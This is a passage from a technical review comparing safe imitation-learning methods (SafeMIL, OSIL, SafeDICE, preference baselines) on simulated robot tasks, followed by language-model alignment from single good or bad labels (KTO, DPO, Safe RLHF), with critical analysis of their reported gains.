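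The algorithm minimises the average divergence instead of the maximum, which is easier to compute but allows large differences in rare states. Burnwal and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agent seldom visits those states. That reasoning is weaker when the penalty changes the policy, because the new policy may visit those states more often.

The penalty strength α adapts during training. If the expected cost of the policy's actions is 1 higher than that of the recorded actions, α rises to 2.7 times its base value, and if it is 1 lower, α falls to 0.37 times the base value. The original problem includes a budget b, but the final loss doesn't, so the base value determines how cautious the policy is. Results on the Circle task were sensitive to this value. The adaptive penalty consistently gave lower costs than a fixed one.

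### The tests and their reference policies

Both papers use the same six simulated tasks from DSRL, a collection of recordings for safe reinforcement learning. In the Walker, Swimmer and Ant tasks, a robot must move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, Goal and Button, a robot must navigate without entering hazards, crossing boundaries or touching obstacles. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and ran each learned policy for 50 trajectories.

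*SafeMIL* uses 50 labelled undesirable trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones for each task, all with more than half of the total reward. The undesirable trajectories came from the top quarter of total cost and the desirable ones from the bottom quarter, leaving out the middle half. The average cost of the undesirable trajectories was 7 to 27 times that of the desirable ones, depending on the task, a clear separation that suits a method that assumes two kinds of trajectory.

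*OSIL* labelled 50 trajectories from the top 30 per cent of total cost and used all the high-return trajectories, whatever their cost, as the unlabelled set. This is a harder and more realistic test, although the learner still benefits because the unlabelled trajectories were selected for performing the task well.

Both papers measure costs relative to a reference policy trained on the true reward and cost of every step. *SafeMIL* uses COptiDICE as the reference, and *OSIL* uses the Constrained Decision Transformer, another offline method. A score of zero means a policy was as safe as the reference, which may itself be unsafe.

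### SafeMIL's results and the 3.7-fold gain

The table shows each method's average cost minus the reference policy's. The last column is the reported improvement over the best competing method. On Swimmer, Ant and Circle, that was T-REX, a method based on pairwise preferences.

| Task | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 5.54× |
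| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 5.97× |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 29.88× |
| Circle | 83.4 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 0.12× |
| Goal | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.86× |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 0.51× |

SafeMIL removed 89 to 98 per cent of plain cloning's excess cost on the speed-limit tasks, but only about half on Circle and Goal. It was no safer than cloning on Button. It kept at least 86 per cent of cloning's return on every task.

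Some runs can have a high cost even when the average is low. On Goal, SafeMIL's average cost was only 5.6 above the reference, but its worst fifth of runs averaged 40.7 above it. Cloning's worst fifth averaged 49.0 above, so SafeMIL made the worst runs only slightly safer. On Ant, the worst fifth averaged 128 above the reference with cloning but only 5 above with SafeMIL.

Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a 3.7-fold improvement over the best baseline. This is the median of the six ratios in the last column, halfway between 1.86 and 5.54. The ratios compare *excess* costs, so the figure doesn't mean that SafeMIL's policies incurred 3.7 times less cost. When SafeMIL's cost is close to the reference, a modest difference in cost can produce a very large ratio. Suppose the reference policy on Ant had a cost of 16, about the same as the desirable recordings. The best competitor's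 actual cost would then be about 42 and SafeMIL's about 17, so the improvement would be about 2.5-fold instead of 30-fold.

The ratio for Button makes even less sense, because all the methods had lower costs than the reference, and dividing two negative numbers doesn't measure safety. The ratio doesn't affect the median as long as it counts as one of the low values. The negative costs also show that COptiDICE was a poor standard on this task, since even plain cloning was safer.

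SafeDICE had a higher cost than plain cloning on three of the six tasks, by a wide margin on Swimmer. Burnwal and colleagues later suggest in *OSIL* that SafeDICE fails because it assumes every trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost. That can't explain its results here, because the unlabelled set contained only those two kinds. The amount of data might matter, since Jang and colleagues gave SafeDICE at least 2,000 unlabelled trajectories in their main experiments.

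### OSIL's results and the 2.8-fold gain

Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL learned low-cost policies on the speed-limit and navigation tasks, with safety comparable to the reference policy's. SafeDICE performed much like cloning on most tasks. Walker was the easiest task, and most competing methods also achieved low costs there.

The claimed improvement over the best baseline is nearly 2.8-fold. This figure comes from performance averaged across all six tasks, with costs scaled so that 0 is the reference policy's cost and 1 is the maximum cost of an episode. Like the SafeMIL ratios, it depends on which cost is set to zero. Averaging before taking the ratio also gives more weight to tasks with large scaled costs, whereas SafeMIL takes the median of one ratio per task.

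The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. The papers also use different unlabelled sets and reference policies, and the OSIL experiments don't compare OSIL with SafeMIL. SafeMIL might do well on OSIL's data, or OSIL's advantage might come mainly from penalising the policy instead of reweighting recordings.

### Which parts of the methods helped

The ablations give mixed support for using bags. On Swimmer, the cost fell and then levelled off as the bag size increased from 1 to 8, 16, 64 and 128, which the theory behind SafeMIL predicts. But on Goal, bags of 1 and 8 gave slightly safer policies than larger ones. One possible reason is that large bags lose information about how strongly a step is associated with violations, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

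Segment length had little effect on SafeMIL. With bags of 128, segments of 1, 5 and 10 steps gave similar costs on Swimmer, and longer segments led to only slightly safer policies on Goal. A one-step segment doesn't show what happened before or after it, so SafeMIL could learn most of what it needed from how often individual steps appeared in the two sets.

In tests on Circle with segment lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30, OSIL performed better and trained faster with shorter segments. Removing the contrastive loss raised the cost on every task except Swimmer and didn't improve the overall return. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps often have similar risk, at least in these simulations.

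More data also helped OSIL on Circle. Its performance declined gradually as the number of labelled trajectories fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and it also declined as the unlabelled set shrank from 673 trajectories to 500, 200 and 100. OSIL remained ahead of the competing methods at every size. But Burnwal and colleagues warn that the agent may fail to avoid behaviours that are missing from the labels entirely, which is a different problem from having few examples of them.

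To test mistakes in the labels, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the undesirable trajectories on Circle with ordinary unlabelled ones. OSIL still did better than the other methods. Its performance worsened as they raised the noise through 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The mixture model explains why this kind of noise is relatively mild. If a fraction q of the labelled examples are random unlabelled trajectories, the density ratio becomes

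$$(1-q)\,\frac{N}{U}+q .$$

In the traffic example with q = 0.20, the ratio for running a red light falls from 3.33 to 2.87, and the ratio for stopping rises from 0 to 0.20. At q = 0.50, the ratios are 2.17 and 0.50. The order stays the same, but the ratios are closer together, so a small sample is more likely to give the wrong order. Biased labels, such as those from the night camera, can reverse the order, but this experiment doesn't test them.

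### Comparing the learned cost with the true cost

Burnwal and colleagues tested the learned cost more directly by comparing the estimated total cost of each unlabelled trajectory with its true total cost from the simulator. They also trained OSIL with the true cost instead of the learned one, which shows how much errors in the learned cost affect the policy.

| Task | Average true cost, undesirable / unlabelled | Learned totals match true totals? | Effect of using the true cost |
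|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 616 / 125 | Yes | Almost none |
| Swimmer | 155 / 110 | Partly | Almost none |
| Ant | 460 / 122 | Yes | Almost none |
| Circle | 248 / 130 | Yes | Better policy |
| Goal | 84 / 39 | Partly | Higher return |
| Button | 169 / 85 | Partly | Higher return |

The learned cost matched the true total cost well on Walker and Ant, where the undesirable trajectories had much higher costs than the unlabelled ones. On Swimmer, where the two average costs were closest, it recovered the true total only partly. The gap between the averages doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Circle had a good match with a smaller relative gap than Goal.

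A close match between the learned and true total costs was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy. On Swimmer, the learned cost was only partly accurate, but it led to a policy almost as good as the one from the true cost. On Circle, the learned totals matched well, but the true cost still led to a better policy. On Goal and Button, the learned cost gave low-cost policies but reduced the return, perhaps because it penalised some harmless steps near the hazards.

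Matching totals is a limited test because different step costs can add up to the same total. The comparison also uses the trajectories from the unlabelled training set, so it doesn't test whether the learned cost would be accurate for new behaviour or in a room with a different layout. Accuracy in such cases is one of the main reasons for learning an explicit cost.

A learner may not need to know the size of each violation to filter out bad trajectories. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a filter trained on 200 trajectories, each labelled only by whether its cost was over budget. The researchers then replaced this label with the trajectory's total cost, changing nothing else except the training loss, which had to suit numerical labels. Across their tests, the numerical costs gave no advantage. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, 19 per cent of the trajectories selected by the filter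 trained on simple labels were unsafe, compared with 24 per cent for the filter trained on numerical costs.

Their explanation is that safety in these simulations depends on a few easily separated features of the state. Each trajectory also has about 1,000 steps, so 200 labels give roughly 200,000 weakly labelled states. The simplicity of the features may help explain why SafeMIL did best on the speed-limit tasks. A learner can recognise speeding largely from the robot's velocity, but it needs the positions of the robot and the obstacles to recognise a dangerous route. The toxicity of a conversation probably depends on more complicated combinations of features.

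### Labels from the simulator

In the SafeMIL and OSIL experiments, the researchers ranked recordings by the simulator's true cost and return, selected the labelled examples from that ranking without any human labelling, and hid the numbers from the learners. These labels are more consistent than accident reports or users' complaints are likely to be. Except in the noise test, every labelled trajectory was among the most costly, and no kind of violation was underreported because of when it happened or who saw it.

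The selection also removed most of the clumsy behaviour, since every trajectory in the main experiments had a high return. Real failures may combine poor performance with harm, as when a lost driver causes an accident. Burnwal and colleagues tested this on Circle and Goal by labelling trajectories with high cost and low return, and including trajectories of every quality in the unlabelled set. None of the methods learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues explain that an agent can perform badly in many ways, such as standing still or going in circles, so a few labelled examples can't cover them all. Most of the unlabelled trajectories still had high returns, so the learners copied efficient behaviour but had too few examples showing that efficient, dangerous behaviour should be avoided.

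SafeMIL and OSIL also appear not to have been tested independently so far. The comparison in *DexDICE* that included SafeDICE covers several other methods, but neither of these two. It does indicate what is achievable with complete information, as three methods trained on the true rewards and costs met the limit on 30, 34 and 35 of the 38 tasks, with a notable loss of return. A policy trained on true costs can therefore be too cautious or unsafe, so a learner that matches it hasn't necessarily solved the task.

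### Other sources of a cost

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) learns a cost from records of whether a safety monitor stopped each run after detecting a violation. The method divides each run's label into step costs that add up to the label, then gives them to a standard offline algorithm for constrained problems. This requirement removes the unknown constant that comparisons leave, because the costs of an uninterrupted run must add up to zero. The division among steps is still uncertain, but the monitor stops the run when it detects the violation, so the stopping time could help locate the fault.

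The records must include runs that the monitor allowed to finish, so they are more informative than a list of failures. They also depend on what the monitor detects. If it detects collisions but not speeding, the learned cost will not penalize speeding.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a cost from unlabelled observations, so it needs neither labelled violations nor recorded actions. It uses this cost to discourage actions that move the agent towards unsafe regions. Because the agent learns through interaction, the method needs a simulator or another environment where practice is acceptable. SafeMIL and OSIL need no practice, but they do need examples of the violations.

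## Pairwise preference methods tested on the same data

Researchers can also turn undesirable and unlabelled recordings into pairs and train an existing preference method on them. *SafeDICE*, *UNIQ*, *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* all include such a method as a baseline, with very different results. The baseline did worse than plain cloning in most of the UNIQ tests, but beat SafeMIL by a wide margin on one of the SafeMIL tasks.

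### T-REX and inverse preference learning

Most of these baselines are based on T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to assign each state a reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher returns. An agent then learns to maximise this reward by acting in the environment.

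The ranking is useful even if every demonstration is poor. A reward that fits the ranking of poor runs may also favour behaviour better than any in the recordings, and the agent can find this behaviour by practising. Brown and colleagues trained simulated robots to run forward using as few as nine poor runs of 1,000 steps each. Nine runs give only 36 pairs, so they sampled 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from the runs. Each segment took the rank of its run, which made some of the labels wrong. Across their robot and video-game tasks, they report that T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

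UNIQ's baseline is inverse preference learning (IPL), a method by Hejna and Sadigh that does without a separate reward network. It relies on the same identity as UNIQ, in which each action-value function Q corresponds to one reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s')\big]-\sum_{\tau_2}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s')\big]\Big).$$

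Training on preferences then produces Q directly, and the policy follows from Q.

### Pairs that nobody judged

All four papers pair an undesirable trajectory with an unlabelled one and record the unlabelled one as preferred. The 50 undesirable and 200 unlabelled trajectories in the SafeMIL experiments allow 10,000 such pairs, but these contain no more information than the original 50 labels. The pairs also distinguish only two levels of quality, whereas a T-REX ranking distinguishes many.

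Each pair matches an undesirable trajectory with an unlabelled one, which may also be undesirable. In the UNIQ experiments, the unlabelled data contained 1,600 undesirable trajectories and 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones, so both trajectories were undesirable in 50, 80 or 94 per cent of pairs. The recorded winner is the worse trajectory in about half of those pairs, so about 25, 40 or 47 per cent of all pairs have the wrong winner.

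These percentages are less exact for the Goal tasks, because the 1,600 "undesirable" trajectories came from a policy trained without a cost limit, and some of them stayed within the limit. On Point-Goal, where the limit was 25, that policy's average cost was 57.8, while the labelled trajectories, all of which exceeded the limit, averaged 80.9. If the labelled trajectories are typical of those that exceeded the limit, 59 to 71 per cent of the policy's trajectories did so. The same calculation gives more than 90 per cent for the Button tasks. The safe policy also exceeded the limit on some Point-Goal runs.

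### The results

The table gives average costs. Each UNIQ cell gives three costs, for unlabelled sets that are 50, 80 and 94 per cent undesirable. The SafeMIL costs are relative to the reference policy, as before. Jang and colleagues and the OSIL paper present their results as graphs, so the table gives only the order for these.

| Paper | Task | Cloning | Preference baseline | Paper's own method |
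|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UNIQ* | Point-Goal | 42.7 / 48.8 / 51.0 | 53.7 / 52.7 / 53.6 | 23.5 / 27.1 / 40.6 |
| | Car-Goal | 43.4 / 52.0 / 56.2 | 51.1 / 54.4 / 56.4 | 15.4 / 31.0 / 53.1 |
| | Point-Button | 92.9 / 118.7 / 130.9 | 114.5 / 122.1 / 129.9 | 12.2 / 19.1 / 55.5 |
| | Car-Button | 132.3 / 191.4 / 223.7 | 165.7 / 209.8 / 230.4 | 35.9 / 65.8 / 144.0 |
| *SafeMIL* | Walker | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
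| | Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| | Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| | Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| | Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| | Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 |
| *SafeDICE* | Walker, Quadruped | highest | middle | lowest |
| | Cartpole | above SafeDICE | abnormal behaviour | lowest |
| | Goal, Button | above SafeDICE | above SafeDICE | lowest |
| *OSIL* | Six tasks overall | highest | middle | lowest |

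IPL had a higher cost than plain cloning in 11 of the 12 UNIQ settings. In the SafeMIL tests, the T-REX baseline had a lower cost than cloning on every task except Goal, where the difference was small. T-REX removed about a third of cloning's excess cost on the three speed-limit tasks and 94 per cent on Circle.

On Circle, T-REX was also much safer than SafeMIL in the worst fifth of runs, where its average cost was 28 above the reference, compared with 107 for SafeMIL. Its return was slightly lower (0.88 against 0.94, where 1 is the reference policy's return). T-REX also had the lower cost on Button, though all the methods were safer than the reference there.

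The results for SafeDICE also conflict. Jang and colleagues found it safer than the preference baseline on all five of their tasks, but Burnwal and colleagues found the baseline safer on five of six in the SafeMIL tests. The number of labels could explain part of the difference. On Walker, Jang and colleagues found that the baseline did about as well as SafeDICE with 50 undesirable trajectories but was sensitive to having fewer. Their main Walker experiment used only ten, while the SafeMIL tests used 50. A network can easily memorise ten trajectories, and SafeDICE probably has some protection against this because it penalises steep changes in its classifier's output.

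### Do the false pairs explain the failures?

Hoang and colleagues attribute IPL's poor results to the false pairs. Most of its comparisons, they say, set one undesirable trajectory against another, so it can't infer the correct preference. This fits the broad pattern across papers. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about 15 per cent of OSIL's pairs have the wrong winner, and its preference baseline did fairly well. (The SafeMIL paper doesn't state what share of its unlabelled set is undesirable.)

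But the explanation doesn't fit the UNIQ results. If false pairs were the main problem, IPL should compare best with cloning when 50 per cent of the unlabelled set is undesirable, but it compares worst there. Its cost exceeds cloning's by 11.0, 7.7, 21.6 and 33.4 on the four tasks at that share, and by only 2.6, 0.2, −1.0 and 6.7 at 94 per cent. On Point-Goal, its cost hardly changes with the share. The earlier theory gives another reason to doubt the explanation, because false pairs of this kind make training noisier without changing which ranking is best.

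IPL ended up closer to the undesirable policy than plain cloning did, whereas a learner that merely failed to extract a preference should end up close to cloning. With the half-safe set on Car-Button, for example, IPL had a higher return (17.6 against 14.1) and a higher cost than cloning, and the policy trained without a cost limit had the highest return and cost.

One possible cause is that IPL's policy copies actions from both sides of each pair, including the labelled undesirable ones. Pooling equal amounts from the two sides would raise the share of undesirable actions from 50 to 75 per cent. IPL's cost with the half-safe set should then lie between cloning's costs at 50 and 80 per cent, and closer to the cost at 80. It does on three of the four tasks, but on Point-Goal it is higher than both. This explanation is only a guess from the pattern of costs, but it would be easy to test by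 having the policy copy only unlabelled actions.

### From a learned score to a policy

The adapted T-REX also lacks the step that made the original effective. Brown and colleagues' agent practises with the learned reward and can discover behaviour that nobody demonstrated. The offline versions can't practise, so they use the reward to weight recorded actions. In both the SafeMIL and OSIL experiments, the baseline's policy maximises

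$$\sum_{(s,a)} r(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

over the unlabelled steps.

The baseline learns its reward by comparing segments of equal length, and these comparisons can't determine a constant added to every step's reward. This conflicts with using the reward to compute cloning weights, because the constant changes those weights.

Suppose 70 per cent of the unlabelled drivers stop at a red light and 30 per cent run it, and training gives stopping a reward 2 higher than running it. If the rewards are 10.5 and 8.5, the cloned policy runs the light 26 per cent of the time, which is little better than plain cloning. If they are 2.5 and 0.5, it runs the light 8 per cent of the time. If they are 0.5 and −1.5, running the light has a negative weight, and training can keep improving its objective forever by making that action less likely. If they are −0.5 and −2.5, training pushes the policy away from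 both actions, so the car might do something that no driver in the recordings did.

All four versions fit the pairs equally well. The comparison loss does not change the constant, and the experiments use weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero, so some rewards are likely to be negative unless the output layer prevents it. Negative weights might explain why Jang and colleagues' preference baseline behaved abnormally on Cartpole, if it used the same weighting.

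Negative weights might also explain the good result on Circle. A negative weight makes a policy actively avoid a bad action, while a nonnegative weight can only make the policy copy it less. SafeMIL's exponential weights are always positive, and adding a constant to every total cost doesn't affect the resulting policy. This makes SafeMIL more predictable, but it may steer the policy away from bad actions less strongly when the learned score is accurate. The published experiments can't settle this, because the SafeMIL paper tests other weightings and bag sizes only on Swimmer and Goal.

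The OSIL paper also compares policies that use the score in different ways. Its preference baseline multiplies the cloning loss by a reward, whereas OSIL penalises the expected cost of the policy's own actions. This penalty can favour safe actions missing from the recordings. Some of OSIL's advantage may therefore come from this difference rather than from a better estimate of cost.

### The same loss on both sides

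SafeMIL and OSIL are closer to the preference baselines than their names suggest. The T-REX baseline in both papers minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\tau_U)-R(\tau_N)\big),$$

where τ_U is an unlabelled segment, τ_N is an undesirable one and R is the sum of the learned rewards. A cost is a reward with the opposite sign, so replacing R with −C gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(\tau_N)-C(\tau_U)\big).$$

This is the comparison loss with which Burnwal and colleagues train OSIL's cost. OSIL adds the contrastive loss described earlier.

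SafeMIL applies the same formula to the average cost of a bag of K segments. When K = 1, the loss becomes the ordinary pairwise loss above, but SafeMIL still differs from the T-REX baseline in two small ways. It discounts later steps slightly, giving the fifth step a weight of 0.96, and it keeps each step's cost between 0 and 1. The costs of two five-step segments can therefore differ by at most 4.9, whereas an unrestricted score for behaviour that never appears in the undesirable set would fall without limit.

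Hoang, Jang and Burnwal and their colleagues object to preference methods because the unlabelled side of a pair may be just as bad. That objection therefore applies to OSIL's loss and to SafeMIL's with K = 1. Larger bags reduce the problem. OSIL's loss includes the false pairs and relies on the unlabelled set having a lower cost on average, as the T-REX baseline does.

SafeMIL's bag-size experiment is the best test of bags against ordinary pairs, because it changes only the bag size K. Large bags helped on Swimmer but did slightly worse than single segments on Goal. The comparison with the T-REX baseline is less informative because the weighting, the discounting and the amount of data all differ. The baseline trains on batches of 128 pairs of segments, while SafeMIL's batches apparently contain 32 pairs of bags with 128 segments in each bag. Each SafeMIL training step would then use 32 times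 as much data, so part of its lead may come from more stable estimates.

For OSIL, an equally useful experiment would remove the contrastive loss and then train two policies from the same learned cost, one with weighted cloning and one with OSIL's penalty. The published ablation removes the contrastive loss but keeps the penalty.

All these experiments compare ways of building and using artificial pairs. No person compared trajectories in any of them, and both kinds of method received the same undesirable labels. IPL's failure in the UNIQ tests and T-REX's success on Circle are therefore not evidence about whether human comparisons are more or less useful than human labels.

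### Comparing labels for the same effort

None of the four papers gives annotators a fixed amount of time and then tests whether labels or comparisons produce a better policy. The answer would depend on what the annotators have to watch. In the traffic example, suppose they have time to watch 100 unlabelled trips, 30 of which involve running a red light. They could label each trip, which would give 30 undesirable examples and 70 acceptable ones. If they instead compared the trips in 50 pairs, on average only 21 pairs would contain one lawful trip and one violation. The other pairs would contain two lawful trips or two violations, so the annotators would have to choose on some other basis, such as smoothness or speed.

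Labels work better in this example because each trip either contains the fault or doesn't. If the trips differed mainly in how close the driver came to pedestrians, comparisons would capture differences of degree that are lost in a good-or-bad label. Comparisons can also be quick. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds per pair, a rate at which an annotator could make 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. But a clip of one or two seconds may not include the fault, and an annotator may have to watch much more of the trip to find it.

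Labelling rare faults is slow if annotators have to search for them. If one trip in a hundred runs a red light, they would have to watch about 1,000 trips to find ten violations. Pairing the same trips at random would give 500 comparisons, of which about ten would include exactly one violation. Accident reports and users' complaints remove the need for this search. A fair test would have to count almost no labelling time for such reports, but include the time needed to check whether they are a biased selection.

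Such a test would also need to give both learners the same unlabelled recordings and train both policies in the same way, or it would repeat the problems of existing comparisons between the methods. If the aim is to stay within a cost budget, pairwise preferences alone would leave the cost function's additive constant unknown, so annotators would have to spend some of the time allotted to the preference method on safety labels. Li and colleagues' method for inferring constraints uses both pairwise preferences and safety labels.

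## Language models trained on separately labelled good and bad answers

Unlike the control experiments, language model training can draw on a large supply of labels from real people, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings users give to answers. Below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives y in response to x.

Developers usually start from a *reference model* π_ref, which has already learned to predict text and often to imitate good answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. They then train π to maximise this reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_ref. The best policy satisfies

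$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The change in an answer's probability therefore reveals its reward, up to one unknown constant per prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this to avoid fitting a separate reward. It defines the *implied reward* r_θ(x,y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the model in training, and minimises

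$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r_\theta(x,y^+)-\beta\,r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The constant cancels because both answers share a prompt. A single thumbs-down has no partner, so the learner needs something else to measure the answer against.

### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for single marks called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. For one marked answer it is

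$$\lambda_D\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\Big]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_N\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)\Big]\ \text{if bad}.$$

The implied reward r_θ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the model's own answers, which equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current model from the reference model. The loss is lower when an answer marked good has an implied reward above this average, or an answer marked bad has one below it. The paper writes λ_U for the weight on bad answers.

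The number β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off. If z₀ is 2, a good answer with an implied reward of 2 has a loss of 0.50, and raising that reward to 12 lowers the loss to 0.27. An implied reward of 12 means that the whole answer is about 160,000 times as likely as before. In an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each token would need to become only about 6 per cent more likely.

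Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat the result as a fixed number during training. The estimate is biased, and later methods define the reference point differently. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes one, BCO, which averages the implied rewards of contrasting answers in the batch.

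The reference point comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some baseline and feel losses more strongly. In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The default version of KTO drops this asymmetry by setting both weights to 1. When the numbers of good and bad marks (n_D and n_N) differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

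$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_N\,n_N}\le\frac32 .$$

With ten bad marks for every good one, each good mark would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one, so the good marks together would carry 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. This range comes from experiments. The paper suggests a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones.

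The rule corrects for the difference in counts, whatever its cause. Suppose an answer in such a dataset has 10 good marks and 40 bad ones. If each good mark has a weight of 10, the good marks count for 100 and the bad ones for 40, so training makes the answer more likely. This is sensible if users report failures more readily than successes, but not if most of the answers are bad.

### A majority vote

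KTO also uses the frequency of marks differently from the logistic losses in earlier sections. Suppose a fraction q of the marks on an answer are good. With equal weights and z₀ held fixed, the average loss is

$$q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\,(r_\theta-z_0).$$

If q is above one half, the loss keeps falling as u rises, so u keeps rising throughout training, whether 60 or 95 per cent of people like the answer. With the usual logarithmic loss, u would stop rising at log(q/(1−q)), which is 0.41 at 60 per cent and 2.94 at 95 per cent. KTO therefore discards the information that noisy judgements can provide about how large u should be.

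In exchange, wrong marks do less damage. The influence of a mark is proportional to σ(u)(1−σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and only 0.02 at u = 4 or −4. If the model has already made an answer much less likely and one person marks it as good, that mark has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that correct marks on difficult answers may also have little effect, so the model may fail to learn something it needs.

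Because of this tradeoff, they recommend KTO when people label answers individually, especially when the numbers of good and bad labels are very unequal. For paired data, they expect DPO to do better when the judgements are consistent and contain few mistakes, and KTO to do better when annotators often contradict one another.

To support the second claim, they prove that DPO can leave a model more likely to give the answer that most people reject. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. DPO's best policy multiplies the original odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gave B a hundred times as often as A, B would still be more common afterwards. KTO would keep moving towards A. DPO's behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, because β is meant to keep the model close to the reference model when the evidence is weak.

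### KTO's original results

In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of pairwise preferences. For KTO, they split each pair, labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. They also ran a version with only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs and halved the data.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
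|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The large gains were only in mathematics and reasoning. Removing the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on each of those two benchmarks. Replacing the loss with a logarithmic one lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points, so ignoring extreme examples seems to have helped with this dataset.

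When a different model, Mistral-7B, was trained on conversations written by volunteers, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original human-approved ones 65 per cent of the time after KTO and 60 per cent after DPO. KTO with one answer per prompt reached 63 per cent using 72 per cent less data. Each figure had a margin of error of almost 4 points, so these differences alone are weak evidence.

In another test, the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good answers used to train Llama-7B with KTO and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. But KTO had no clear advantage on the Pythia models, and all these models are now several generations old.

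### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero

KTO's reference point changes with the model, so it doesn't mark a fixed level of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) had already used labels on individual answers to mark one. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence. They then compared answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, annotators may judge a detailed reply more helpful and a refusal more harmless.

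The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The cost model C learns from both the harm comparisons and the labels. If y_w is the more harmful answer of a pair and y_l the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term leaves the additive constant unknown. The other two fix it with the imaginary comparison that Li, Ruan and Geng later used for constraints, except that the boundary between safe and harmful is at a cost of zero instead of the budget b.

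For example, if annotators judge answer A more harmful than answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's cost is 1 higher than B's. If they also mark A as harmful 62 per cent of the time and B 38 per cent of the time, A's cost must be 0.5 and B's −0.5. A cost of zero means that annotators are equally likely to call an answer harmful or safe, so the zero point depends on their instructions and standards.

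Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they required only that the average cost, plus an adjustable margin d, be at most zero. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful answers in the average. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −2 and 10 per cent have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, and the model meets the requirement when d is zero.

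During training, a multiplier sets the penalty on cost. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average is below it, so training then gives more weight to helpfulness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that also take images.

After three rounds, annotators marked 2.45 per cent of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B, the 2023 model that Dai and colleagues started with. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated the new answers as more helpful. After the first round, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement comes from the whole procedure, not just the cost model.

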